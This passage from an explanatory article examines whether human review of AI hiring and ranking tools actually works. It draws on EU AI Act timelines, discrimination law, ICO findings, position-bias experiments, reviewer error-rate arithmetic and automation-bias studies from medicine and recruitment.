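Most of the prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk requirements don't apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The EU attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

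Many tools may remain exempt after the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. If a system is on the market before that date, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. New copies of the same model sold after that date are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. A company could therefore keep using an old ranking tool indefinitely without these duties, provided that the vendor never changes its design significantly. Vendors update their software constantly, so how many tools stay exempt will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

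There is also no finished standard for human oversight, so for now a vendor that wants to prove its oversight measures are good enough has to make its own case. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, the law presumes that its system complies with the matching requirement. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft on oversight, prEN 18229-3, with a German publication date of 7 August 2026 and a public enquiry ending on 7 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

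### Discrimination by a tool that people supervise

Employers can be liable for a ranking that discriminates even before 2027. EU and UK equality law cover indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The Commission's draft guidelines cite the Court of Justice's 2008 *Feryn* judgment to show that EU equality law already applies when people seek a job.

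Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 applicants are over 40, and that one in ten applicants is suitable in both age groups. The tool's top 200 includes 50 older and 150 younger applicants, which is 12.5% of the older group and 25% of the younger. The second manager reads those 200 files without bias and advances every suitable applicant among them, 20 older and 60 younger. The tool left 20 other suitable applicants out of the top 200, all of them over 40. Overall, 5% of older applicants and 10% of younger ones advance, so an older applicant still has half the chance of a younger one.

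Her fairness doesn't help them because she never sees their files. The first manager, reading everything equally well, would advance 40 older and 60 younger applicants, or 10% of each group. So a human reviewer can remove the disparity, but only if the review includes the people the tool has put at a disadvantage.

US law has a similar concept, disparate impact, which can apply to a single stage of a selection process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer couldn't defend a test that disproportionately screened out Black candidates by pointing to a balanced final result. By that reasoning, an employer whose tool disproportionately excludes people from a protected group can't necessarily fix the problem by favouring the group's remaining candidates at interview.

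*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the software's supplier can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions.

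In July 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025, the judge preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and anyone relying on the case should check for later rulings. But the 2024 decision shows that a supplier can't count on getting such a case dismissed at the outset by arguing that its customers make the final decision.

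An employer that wants to check its tool for these effects may need data on ethnicity, disability or other sensitive characteristics, which data protection law restricts. The July amendment to the AI Act allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and subject to safeguards, but it does not require them to check for bias.

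### Accountability and "humanwashing"

In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). In hiring, this would mean asking who is accountable for the whole ranking, including the 800 files that nobody opened. The manager can't sensibly be held accountable for those files if she chose neither the tool nor the cut-off.

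In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because organisations use it to imply a system is safe without explaining what the human does. They also think the loop is a bad metaphor. A person controlling a robot remotely receives information from its sensors and sends instructions back. A hiring decision has no such return path, so calling the recruiter part of a loop suggests a kind of control she may not have.

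Their more serious complaint is that a law that applies only when no human is involved gives organisations a reason to involve one, or at least to say that they have. This incentive is real for the safeguards that depend on the absence of a human. They overstate it, however, when they write that the GDPR's right of access applies only to solely automated decisions, since people can ask for their personal data however an organisation decides about them.

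The best reply is that the AI Act largely avoids this problem. Adding a reviewer doesn't improve a system's classification, and the vendor must meet the oversight requirement as well as all the others. Even poor human involvement can do some good, if the figures from Michigan's fraud accusations are a fair comparison. Wilson and colleagues don't dispute that people and machines can work well together, but they ask who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene and whether it makes any difference.

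That reply works less well for data protection law, where an organisation can still avoid certain safeguards by showing that a human was meaningfully involved. The main protection against humanwashing there is that regulators demand evidence of what the reviewer did, which works only if somebody checks it.

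## How a ranking decides what the reviewer sees

How a manager reviews 1,000 applications depends largely on which ones she opens, and she probably uses the ranking to choose. A radiologist who gets a recommendation about a single scan at least has the scan in front of her. The manager has far more files than she can comfortably read, and the suitable applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected are all among those she has least reason to open. The cut-off makes this worse because applicants with nearly the same score can be treated very differently. If it falls after place 200, the applicant in place 201 gets a rejection email without anyone reading the application.

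### What the ICO found at 37 employers

The ICO's recruitment study, which ran from March 2025 to January 2026, looked at how this happens in real companies. The ICO found employers by searching the web and reading customer case studies on the sites of more than ten tool suppliers. It then checked privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions, and picked a mix of sectors, suppliers and recruitment stages. It held 16 video meetings and 21 email discussions. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO read documents such as their data protection impact assessments.

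Most of the employers called their tools decision support because they generally required hiring managers to review the scores and select candidates for the next stage by hand. But the ICO found that the employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers gave priority to the highest scorers. They rubber-stamped the rejection of low scorers or, in some cases, didn't intervene at all. A single recruitment round could therefore contain both human and automated decisions, depending on an applicant's score.

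The ICO reports in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) that all 16 employers it thought were probably automating decisions have committed to acting on its recommendations. It also reports that the conflict between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected people.

The study covered employers' processes but not their outcomes, so it can't show how many suitable applicants they lost. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

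In one of the ICO's cases, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. She is trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though every answer was available to her on the dashboard. The problem may have been her training, since she could review all the scores by glancing at the labels without reading any answers.

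The ICO contrasts this with a similar tool that analyses interview answers and ranks the candidates by suitability. This recruiter, unlike the first, considers even the lowest-ranked candidates. They go through every score and profile, including the answers, can also consult CVs, and decide whether each person progresses. This counts as meaningful human involvement even though the recruiter can see the ranking throughout.

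A third example, from the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, is closest to the invented company. A tool automatically rejects everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. The manager interviews the highest scorers and manually rejects the others without considering every application. The ICO considers both sets of rejections automated decisions, even though the manager entered the second set herself, so only the people she interviews get a human decision.

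### How much position matters

Employers choose people near the top of a list more often, but a decent ranking also puts better people there, so selection rates alone don't show how much position matters. One online marketplace for professionals measured the effect of position by swapping some search results at random. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports a large effect, but a much smaller one than the company had estimated from its earlier, non-randomised data.

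*Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on job applications, covering 106,788 employers who posted jobs on an online freelance market in September and October 2021. Applicants could bid for one of three places at the top of an employer's list. For some employers, the winning bidders moved to the top without any label, while for others the bids had no effect. Because applicants bid in both groups, the researchers could separate the effect of a high place from the effect of bidders being stronger applicants to begin with.

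A top-three place alone made an applicant 20.3% more likely to get an interview and 32.5% more likely to get the job. The increase in hiring was only about one percentage point, because few applications on the site succeed. Employers made no more hires overall, so the bidders gained at the expense of other applicants. The researchers found no difference in how satisfied employers were afterwards. These freelance jobs typically attracted a few dozen applicants at most, and the effect may be different in a list of 1,000.

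Position matters even when the whole list fits on one screen. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) asked 1,079 online workers to act as employers and rank their top four of ten candidates. In the simpler of their two models, moving a candidate down about three places roughly halved the odds of being the first choice, after allowing for reviews, reliability and experience. Three of the ten candidates were women. For moving jobs, women made up 10.3% of first choices when the list followed the platform's own ranking and 22.0% when the order was random. Across all four choices the gap was much smaller, 23.3% against 27.3%. The participants had some reason to trust the order, since the researchers had told them that the algorithm used full résumés that participants couldn't see.

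In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025), 142 online workers each shortlisted candidates for ten jobs, choosing one or three from a ranked list of 10 or 20. For half the jobs, the researchers wrote profiles that were meant to be equally suitable, so someone who ignored the order would have chosen about half the shortlist from the bottom half of the list. Participants chose 31% of their shortlisted candidates from there. For the other jobs, where candidates differed more, they chose 18% from the bottom half, but the candidates there were often less suitable.

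When participants had to click to see a candidate's full details, 22% of their choices came from the bottom half of the list, compared with 27% when the details were already open. Telling them that an AI had selected the list made no significant difference. So the tendency to choose candidates near the top doesn't seem to depend on knowing that an AI was involved, and warning a manager about AI may not do much to weaken it.

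Online workers aren't recruiters, but Fabris and colleagues also watched 12 people with recruiting experience do a version of the task. Most read from the top down. Four said that neither the ranking nor candidates' demographics would affect their choice. Most also wrongly assumed that the list was sorted by years of experience or number of matching skills, when it was sorted by a combined rating of suitability. A recruiter who thinks the list is sorted by experience might stop reading early because she believes everyone further down has less.

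Position also affects fairness between groups. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an approach that measures each candidate's exposure, the attention their place in the list is likely to bring, which a yes-or-no measure of selection misses. But equal exposure may not be enough to ensure fairness. When Fabris and colleagues used an order that favoured European candidates, non-Europeans were on average 22% less likely to make the shortlist. When the order favoured non-Europeans instead, the two groups were about equally likely to make it, and non-Europeans never gained an advantage. An employer therefore has to check who makes the shortlist as well as who appears near the top.

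The order of files can still influence a manager who reads every one. The Behavioural Insights Team, a behavioural science consultancy, had about 150 people rate real applicants' answers from 1 to 5, in random order. The first answer in a batch averaged 3.52, against 3.35 overall, a gap as large as the one between 1st and 12th place among the 80 candidates. An average answer also scored worse after an excellent one and better after a poor one. The consultancy had an interest in this result because its spin-out sells a hiring tool that shuffles answers, but randomising the order is a sound way to test for order effects.

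*The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) presents a mathematical model in which a reviewer's error varies between similar candidates because she grows tired as she reads. In the consultancy's experiment, ratings of the first question instead moved about 17% closer to the group average between the first answer and the last. Practice may therefore outweigh fatigue for a while, though nobody in that experiment read for 83 hours.

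### Cut-offs, colours and filters

The difference in score between neighbouring places varied widely in the real lists that Sühr and colleagues collected. In one list, the platform scored fourth place 0.8485 and fifth place 0.8481. In another, it scored second place 0.7764 and third place 0.7241, a gap about 130 times as large. An employer who shortlists a fixed number of people may cut off the list at either kind of gap.

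The scores can also be unstable. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) had four large language models score résumés from 0 to 100 and separately decide whether to shortlist them. The cut-off that best matched a model's scores to its own decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across the models, so a score of 65 would suggest that one model would shortlist the candidate and another would reject them. When the models compared two résumés, they chose the stronger one more often if it came second.

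Other tests support this. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), the final judgements of three models differed on 39% of résumés. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models didn't consistently pick the better-qualified candidate or reliably abstain when two candidates were equally qualified. Specialised hiring tools may do better than general-purpose models, but an employer shouldn't treat a one-point gap at the cut-off as meaningful unless the vendor can show that it is.

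*Search and Signaling on an Online Labor Market* (Lu, 2018) used more than 1.5 million applications by freelancers to measure how the cut-off for an algorithm's recommendation affects applicants on either side of it. The recommendation made applicants about 50% more likely to be hired than others of similar observable quality. About 70% of that advantage came from employers being more likely to view them. Once an employer had interviewed someone, the recommendation had no influence on the hiring decision. This is encouraging about interviews, but it doesn't help applicants whose files employers never open.

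Colour bands add more cut-offs and hide the scores behind them. If green starts at 71, a candidate with 70 looks the same as one with 50 and quite different from one with 71. Bands do avoid the false precision of putting 1,000 people in strict order, but they work badly when managers use a colour to decide how closely to read an application, as in the ICO's case.

The default sort order and filters also matter, partly because the manager may not have chosen them. *Filtering the labor pool* describes a randomised experiment in which some employers in an online labour market could filter candidates by characteristics. Those employers interviewed 28.9% fewer low-quality applicants per job, but also 36.9% fewer high-quality ones, because the filters removed good people who lacked the obvious signals. The study measured quality with a machine-learning estimate of things the employers couldn't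 see.

Those employers at least knew they had filters. Suppose the invented company's tool applies a pass mark that removes 300 applicants before the dashboard loads. A manager who reads all 700 files on her screen could believe she has reviewed everyone. She needs to know how many people applied, how many she can see, and what removed the rest.

### Sampling below the line

The second manager can't find the 20 suitable applicants among the other 800, however carefully she reads the top 200. Reading some of the 800 at random is an easy way to learn whether there are suitable applicants among them.

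Suppose she reads 40 files. The chance that the first isn't one of the 20 is 780 in 800. If it isn't, the chance that the second isn't either is 779 in 799, and so on. Multiplying all 40 fractions gives about a 35% chance that she misses all 20. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, she has to read about 110 files, which takes a little over nine hours at five minutes each. On average, those 110 files would contain fewer than three of the 20.

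Finding no suitable applicants in a small sample is only weak evidence that the tool didn't reject any. Even if there were 56 suitable applicants among the 800, a sample of 40 would miss them all about one time in 20. If the reviewer does find one, she knows the tool rejects suitable people, and she can look for what it got wrong and read similar files.

Reviewing a sample tests the tool, but people outside the sample still get no review. Good results from 110 files might justify continuing to use the tool, but the other 690 rejections would still be automated decisions.

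### Remedies and what they cost

The table compares several ways of choosing which files to read at the invented company. It assumes that the manager judges every file perfectly, and the figures for random selections are averages.

| Files the manager reads | Hours | Suitable applicants found, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 200 | 17 | 80 |
| Random 200 of the 1,000 | 17 | 20 |
| Top 200, plus a random 110 of the rest | 26 | About 83 |
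| Top 400 | 33 | About 85 if the order below 200 is no better than chance, up to 100 if it is very good |
| All 1,000 | 83 | 100 |

Random order is fairer than ranked order only among applicants whom the manager will read. If she shuffles all 1,000 and stops after 200, she loses three-quarters of the suitable applicants she would have found with the ranking. She loses almost nothing by shuffling only the 200 she has already decided to read in full, and nobody then gains from always coming first. Randomising some positions can be practical even in a live service. The marketplace for professionals that exchanged search positions reported a tolerable overall loss, with small average effects on contacts and matches.

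Hiding the scores lets the reviewer form her own view first, but it achieves little if the list stays in score order, because the order reveals most of the same information. It also deprives her of information that may be better than her own judgement. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. This is a reason not to overrule a useful test on a hunch, but it doesn't show that someone who reads a rejected applicant's file carefully will do worse. A company could reduce the loss by showing the reviewer the score after she has written down her assessment.

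A company that has its manager read by band treats everyone in a band as tied and decides beforehand how many files she must read from each band, and how thoroughly. This suits imprecise scores and prevents her from quietly skimming the red band. It saves no time if she has to read every band in full. If she reads only part of the red band, the people whose files she doesn't read are in the same legal position as people left out of a sample.

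Reading the top 400 applicants instead of the top 200 doubles the work. It makes most sense when the scores are roughly right but noisy, because the tool's mistakes would then lie just below the cut-off. If the tool misreads something specific, such as a career break, suitable applicants could be anywhere in the ranking, and a random sample of all 800 is more likely to reveal the problem.

*Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that gives recruiters a second list of candidates whose rank is especially uncertain. Recruiters can choose how many of these candidates to see. This directs extra reading to the candidates with the least certain ranks, which should be more efficient than reading down the main list in order. But this depends on the tool estimating its uncertainty well. A tool that gives everyone with a career break a low score with high confidence wouldn't put any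 of them on the second list.

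## How often people catch a wrong recommendation

The manager who opens all 1,000 files still has to notice which of the tool's recommendations are wrong. Two rates measure how well she detects these errors. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones that she rejects. Both matter, because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, lists detecting and overriding wrong outputs among the measures of whether oversight works.

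### When a review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose the tool is wrong in a share p of cases, and the reviewer has a hit rate of h and a false-alarm rate of f. She corrects an error in a share p × h of all cases and introduces a new one in a share (1 − p) × f. Her review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f

Among the 800 rejections, 20 are wrong, so p is 0.025. Even a reviewer who seems fairly competent, with h = 0.6 and f = 0.05, increases the number of errors from 20 to 47. She advances 12 of the 20 suitable applicants and misses 8, but she also advances 39 of the 780 unsuitable ones.

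This happens because the pile contains 39 right rejections for every wrong one, so she removes more errors than she adds only if her hit rate, h, is more than 39 times her false-alarm rate, f. With a hit rate of 60%, she would have to keep her false-alarm rate below about 1.5%. Even if she found all 20 suitable applicants, wrongly advancing more than 20 of the others would add more errors than she removed.

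This count gives a wrongful rejection the same weight as a needless advance, although they aren't equally bad. The reviewer needlessly advances 39 people while correcting 12 wrongful rejections, so even without counting the 67 hours of reading, the review is worthwhile only if a wrongful rejection is more than 3.25 times as bad as a needless advance. Many employers would probably accept that ratio if the next stage is a short phone call, but they might not if it is a full day at an assessment centre.

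The same reviewer removes far more errors among the top 200, where 120 of the recommendations are wrong. She corrects 72 of them and wrongly drops 4 suitable people, which leaves 52 errors. A company that only wanted fewer errors would have her review this group, although later interviews would catch many of those mistakes anyway.

It also matters which recommendations she overrides. Suppose she ignores the tool and judges every file herself, with the same accuracy a on all of them. Then h = a and f = 1 − a, and the inequality reduces to a > 1 − p, so she has to be more accurate than the tool, which is correct on 97.5% of the 800. If she overrides at random, h equals f, and she helps only if the tool is wrong more than half the time. A reviewer who is less accurate than the tool can still improve on it, but only if she overrides it mainly where it is wrong. To do that, she usually needs information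 that the tool lacks or has misread.

Frequent agreement with a good tool can therefore be sensible. It becomes automation bias when the reviewer agrees because she hasn't checked enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring advice, quotes a standard definition with two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong recommendation, as when the manager accepts a rejection that the file in front of her contradicts. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, the manager may not notice that half of an applicant's CV failed to upload if the dashboard shows no warning.

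### Doctors given wrong advice

Much of the best evidence on how often people catch wrong recommendations comes from medicine, because researchers can often establish the right diagnosis without relying on the doctor or the AI.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) reports an experiment on whether people notice that a system is failing. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They describe all the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the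 last ten. In the last ten cases, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so they caught 58% of its wrong recommendations there. They resisted the AI to some extent, since they were more accurate than it was in the last three blocks, but they would have done even better without it. Half of them also answered once before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers didn't decline significantly.

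The first block is closer to normal use. The AI was right 90% of the time, but participants who had its help were right only 81% of the time, so their review added errors. They must have rejected more than 9% of its right answers, even if they missed all its mistakes. If they caught its mistakes at the 58% rate of the last block, they rejected about 16% of its right answers. A manager with a 16% false-alarm rate would needlessly advance about 125 of the 780 unsuitable applicants, so the 5% in the example may be too low.

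Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

Review worked much better in an experiment run from a Beijing teaching hospital. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, once with an AI and once without it, two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The AI alone was right in about 91% of cases, so clinicians using it were more accurate on average than either the clinicians or the AI alone.

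Both rates can be calculated from the researchers' breakdown of all 8,000 assisted readings. Clinicians reached the right answer about 67% of the time when the AI was wrong, and went wrong about 0.7% of the time when it was right. A manager with those rates would advance 13 of the 20 suitable applicants and about five unsuitable ones, so a useful review of the 800 is at least possible.

Even these clinicians did worse when they saw a wrong answer from the AI. On the scans that it misread, they were right about 77% of the time working alone and about 67% with its help. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. These readings account for 45.5% of all mistakes in the assisted round. All 20 clinicians whom the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

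The conditions were favourable for catching errors. The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's right and wrong diagnoses and told them not to depend on it completely, particularly when its confidence was low. The screen showed that confidence for every scan. Someone who knows what to look for can also usually see a torn ligament, whereas it is harder to tell whether an applicant would be good at a job.

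Other medical studies report both better and much worse results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

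*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites work by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

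| Task | Reviewers | Wrong recommendations that they put right |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, supposed AI | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% |
| Mammograms, supposed AI | Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% |
| Mammograms, supposed AI | Very experienced radiologists | 46% |
| Mammograms, 2004 study | Experienced physicians | 52% to 67% |
| Heart sounds, last block | Doctors and final-year students | 58% |
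| Knee MRI | Clinicians from 20 hospitals | About 67% |
| Electrocardiograms | Clinicians | About 75% |

The range is too wide for an employer to know what to expect. A manager would rescue four of the 20 suitable applicants at the bottom of the range and 15 at the top. Experience helped considerably with the supposed mammogram AI, but the most experienced radiologists still missed more than half of its errors. Experience made no difference in the heart sound experiment.

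### Judging first and other remedies

If seeing the AI's answer sways reviewers towards it, an obvious remedy is to have them give their own answer first. Schlicker and colleagues tested this kind of technique, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Half of their participants saw the AI's recommendation before they classified each sound. The other half classified the sound, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

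Judging first didn't help, although the researchers had predicted it would. The two groups performed about equally well overall. In the last block, those who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and wide variation between them, the 13-point gap could easily be chance, so this is better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm.

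As the AI got worse, participants' ratings of confidence in their own diagnoses fell before their ratings of trust in the AI did. They had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so when it disagreed with them, they may have concluded that the mistakes were their own. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively.

This weakens the case for hiding an applicant's score until the manager has written down her own assessment. But an earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance, so the question is still open. In the heart sound experiment, only the final answers got worse, so a written first assessment would preserve a judgement that the manager might later abandon. Her employer could then review any case where she changed her mind to match the tool.

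Explanations don't reliably help people catch wrong recommendations either. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the biased predictions came with explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points. Explanations may help reviewers who can tell good ones from bad, but the clinicians in this experiment mostly could not tell the difference.

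A different approach is to withhold the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers found a range of outputs in which the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that hiding its answers in that range would have cut automation bias by 41.7%, but this was a simulation using existing readings, not a test with people. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports further simulations in which hiding doubtful predictions helped when the human was better than the model, but showing every prediction was better when the model was more accurate.

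*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* surveyed review articles on the subject and found that they mostly recommend remedies without compiling evidence on whether they work.

### Biased hiring recommendations

In hiring, researchers have mainly studied whether people correct a tool that favours one group. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants did one round without recommendations and three with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

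Without AI recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI was severely biased, recommending every candidate from one group and none from the other, participants followed its recommendations about 90% of the time for high-status jobs, whichever group it favoured. When the bias was moderate, the researchers found no significant difference between participants' choices and the AI's recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed them in some conditions.

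Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the screening seemed to increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but the individual comparisons behind that figure weren't statistically significant.

These figures aren't hit rates in the usual sense, because the four main candidates were equally qualified. A participant who took the AI's advice never chose a worse person and had no particular reason to reject any single recommendation. The discrimination was visible only as a pattern across recommendations. A manager who checks files one at a time can easily miss it too, because each rejection may be defensible by itself. Less reassuringly, participants chose the clearly unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, which the researchers excluded for inattention.

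The European Commission's Joint Research Centre seems at first to have found the opposite. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done in an earlier task. The recruiters' applicants had added up numbers, and the bankers' applicants had played a game about repaying money. Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had.

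Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. If they rejected right and wrong recommendations equally often, their overrides were no better than random overrides, which help only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

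Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the problem to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. But the discriminatory AI still influenced the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI did not, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. A slight push in the same direction over more than 5,700 choices can result in discrimination against a group even if people ignore most of the recommendations.

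Americans with four minutes followed their AI much more closely than the Europeans did, perhaps because the Europeans knew what their AI favored and had just stated their own preferences. Neither experiment supports the idea that adding a person will remove a tool's bias. To remove it, a company has to look at results across many applicants, which a manager reading one file at a time can't do.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

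Recruiters who distrust a tool can also override it too often. The best field evidence comes from Hoffman and colleagues, who studied 15 firms that introduced a hiring test at different times across 131 locations. This let them compare hires made with and without the test.

The test put each applicant in a high, middle or low group. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of the study, the firms encouraged managers to consider the result but left the decision to them. The measure of success was how long new employees stayed, and introducing the test increased this by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions to the test's ranking hired people who left sooner.

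These managers' exceptions probably included too many false alarms to satisfy the inequality. They had met or spoken to applicants and might have known things the test didn't measure, but on average this didn't make up for their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that managers often overrule the test because of bias or error, not only because they know something useful.

The study is a limited guide to reviewing rejections. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, and managers may have had other aims, such as filling a vacancy quickly. The researchers didn't assign exceptions at random, so managers who made many may have differed in other ways from those who made few. The researchers also couldn't observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed.

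### When people do catch the errors

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at catching a faulty tool's mistakes. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the tool the county gave them, which condensed hundreds of pieces of administrative data into one risk score. The guidelines strongly encouraged an investigation for the highest scores.

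The county later found that the system had miscalculated some of the data behind the scores, including families' earlier contact with child welfare services. The workers could still look up the correct records, and according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the research, they took these into account. They also sent some low-scoring cases for investigation based on their experience and information from outside the tool.

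This evidence comes from work with real families, so it shows what people can do better than a simulation would. It also helps to explain when they can do it. The workers had authority to disagree with the score, and they could catch errors by comparing it with the call they had heard and the underlying records. A hiring manager who sees only a fit score and a colour has nothing to compare the score with. Even the CV may not help her if the tool scored a video interview that she hasn't watched.

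*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people alone were better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI alone was better. This fits the inequality, because a reviewer who is generally less accurate than the tool has to choose her overrides unusually well to improve on it.

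Those averages may partly reflect how researchers design experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same research and found that most experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better in experiments that did. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint performance when participants also got this feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't. People plausibly have to see a tool fail before they can learn when to doubt it, but the effect of feedback is still tentative because the reanalysis compares different experiments, which may differ in other ways.

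Hiring provides very little of this feedback, and the feedback is one-sided. The reviewer in the example overrides 51 of the 800 rejections. When the company interviews those people, she learns that 39 were unsuitable, but she never learns about the eight suitable applicants she left in the reject pile. If she responds by overriding the tool less often, as would be natural, she'll miss more suitable applicants. In follow-up interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals made a related complaint that without feedback they couldn't judge how the AI or they themselves had performed.

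### Why reviewers miss errors

Workload is the simplest cause. The manager can't properly compare an application with a job description in 30 seconds. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based preselection of job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the system's output affected the quality of their decisions. AI can also create new checking work. Healthcare workers and other experts interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried about having to cross-check every area a system highlights on a chest X-ray. Some would have preferred to have a person read the scan first and the AI then look for mistakes.

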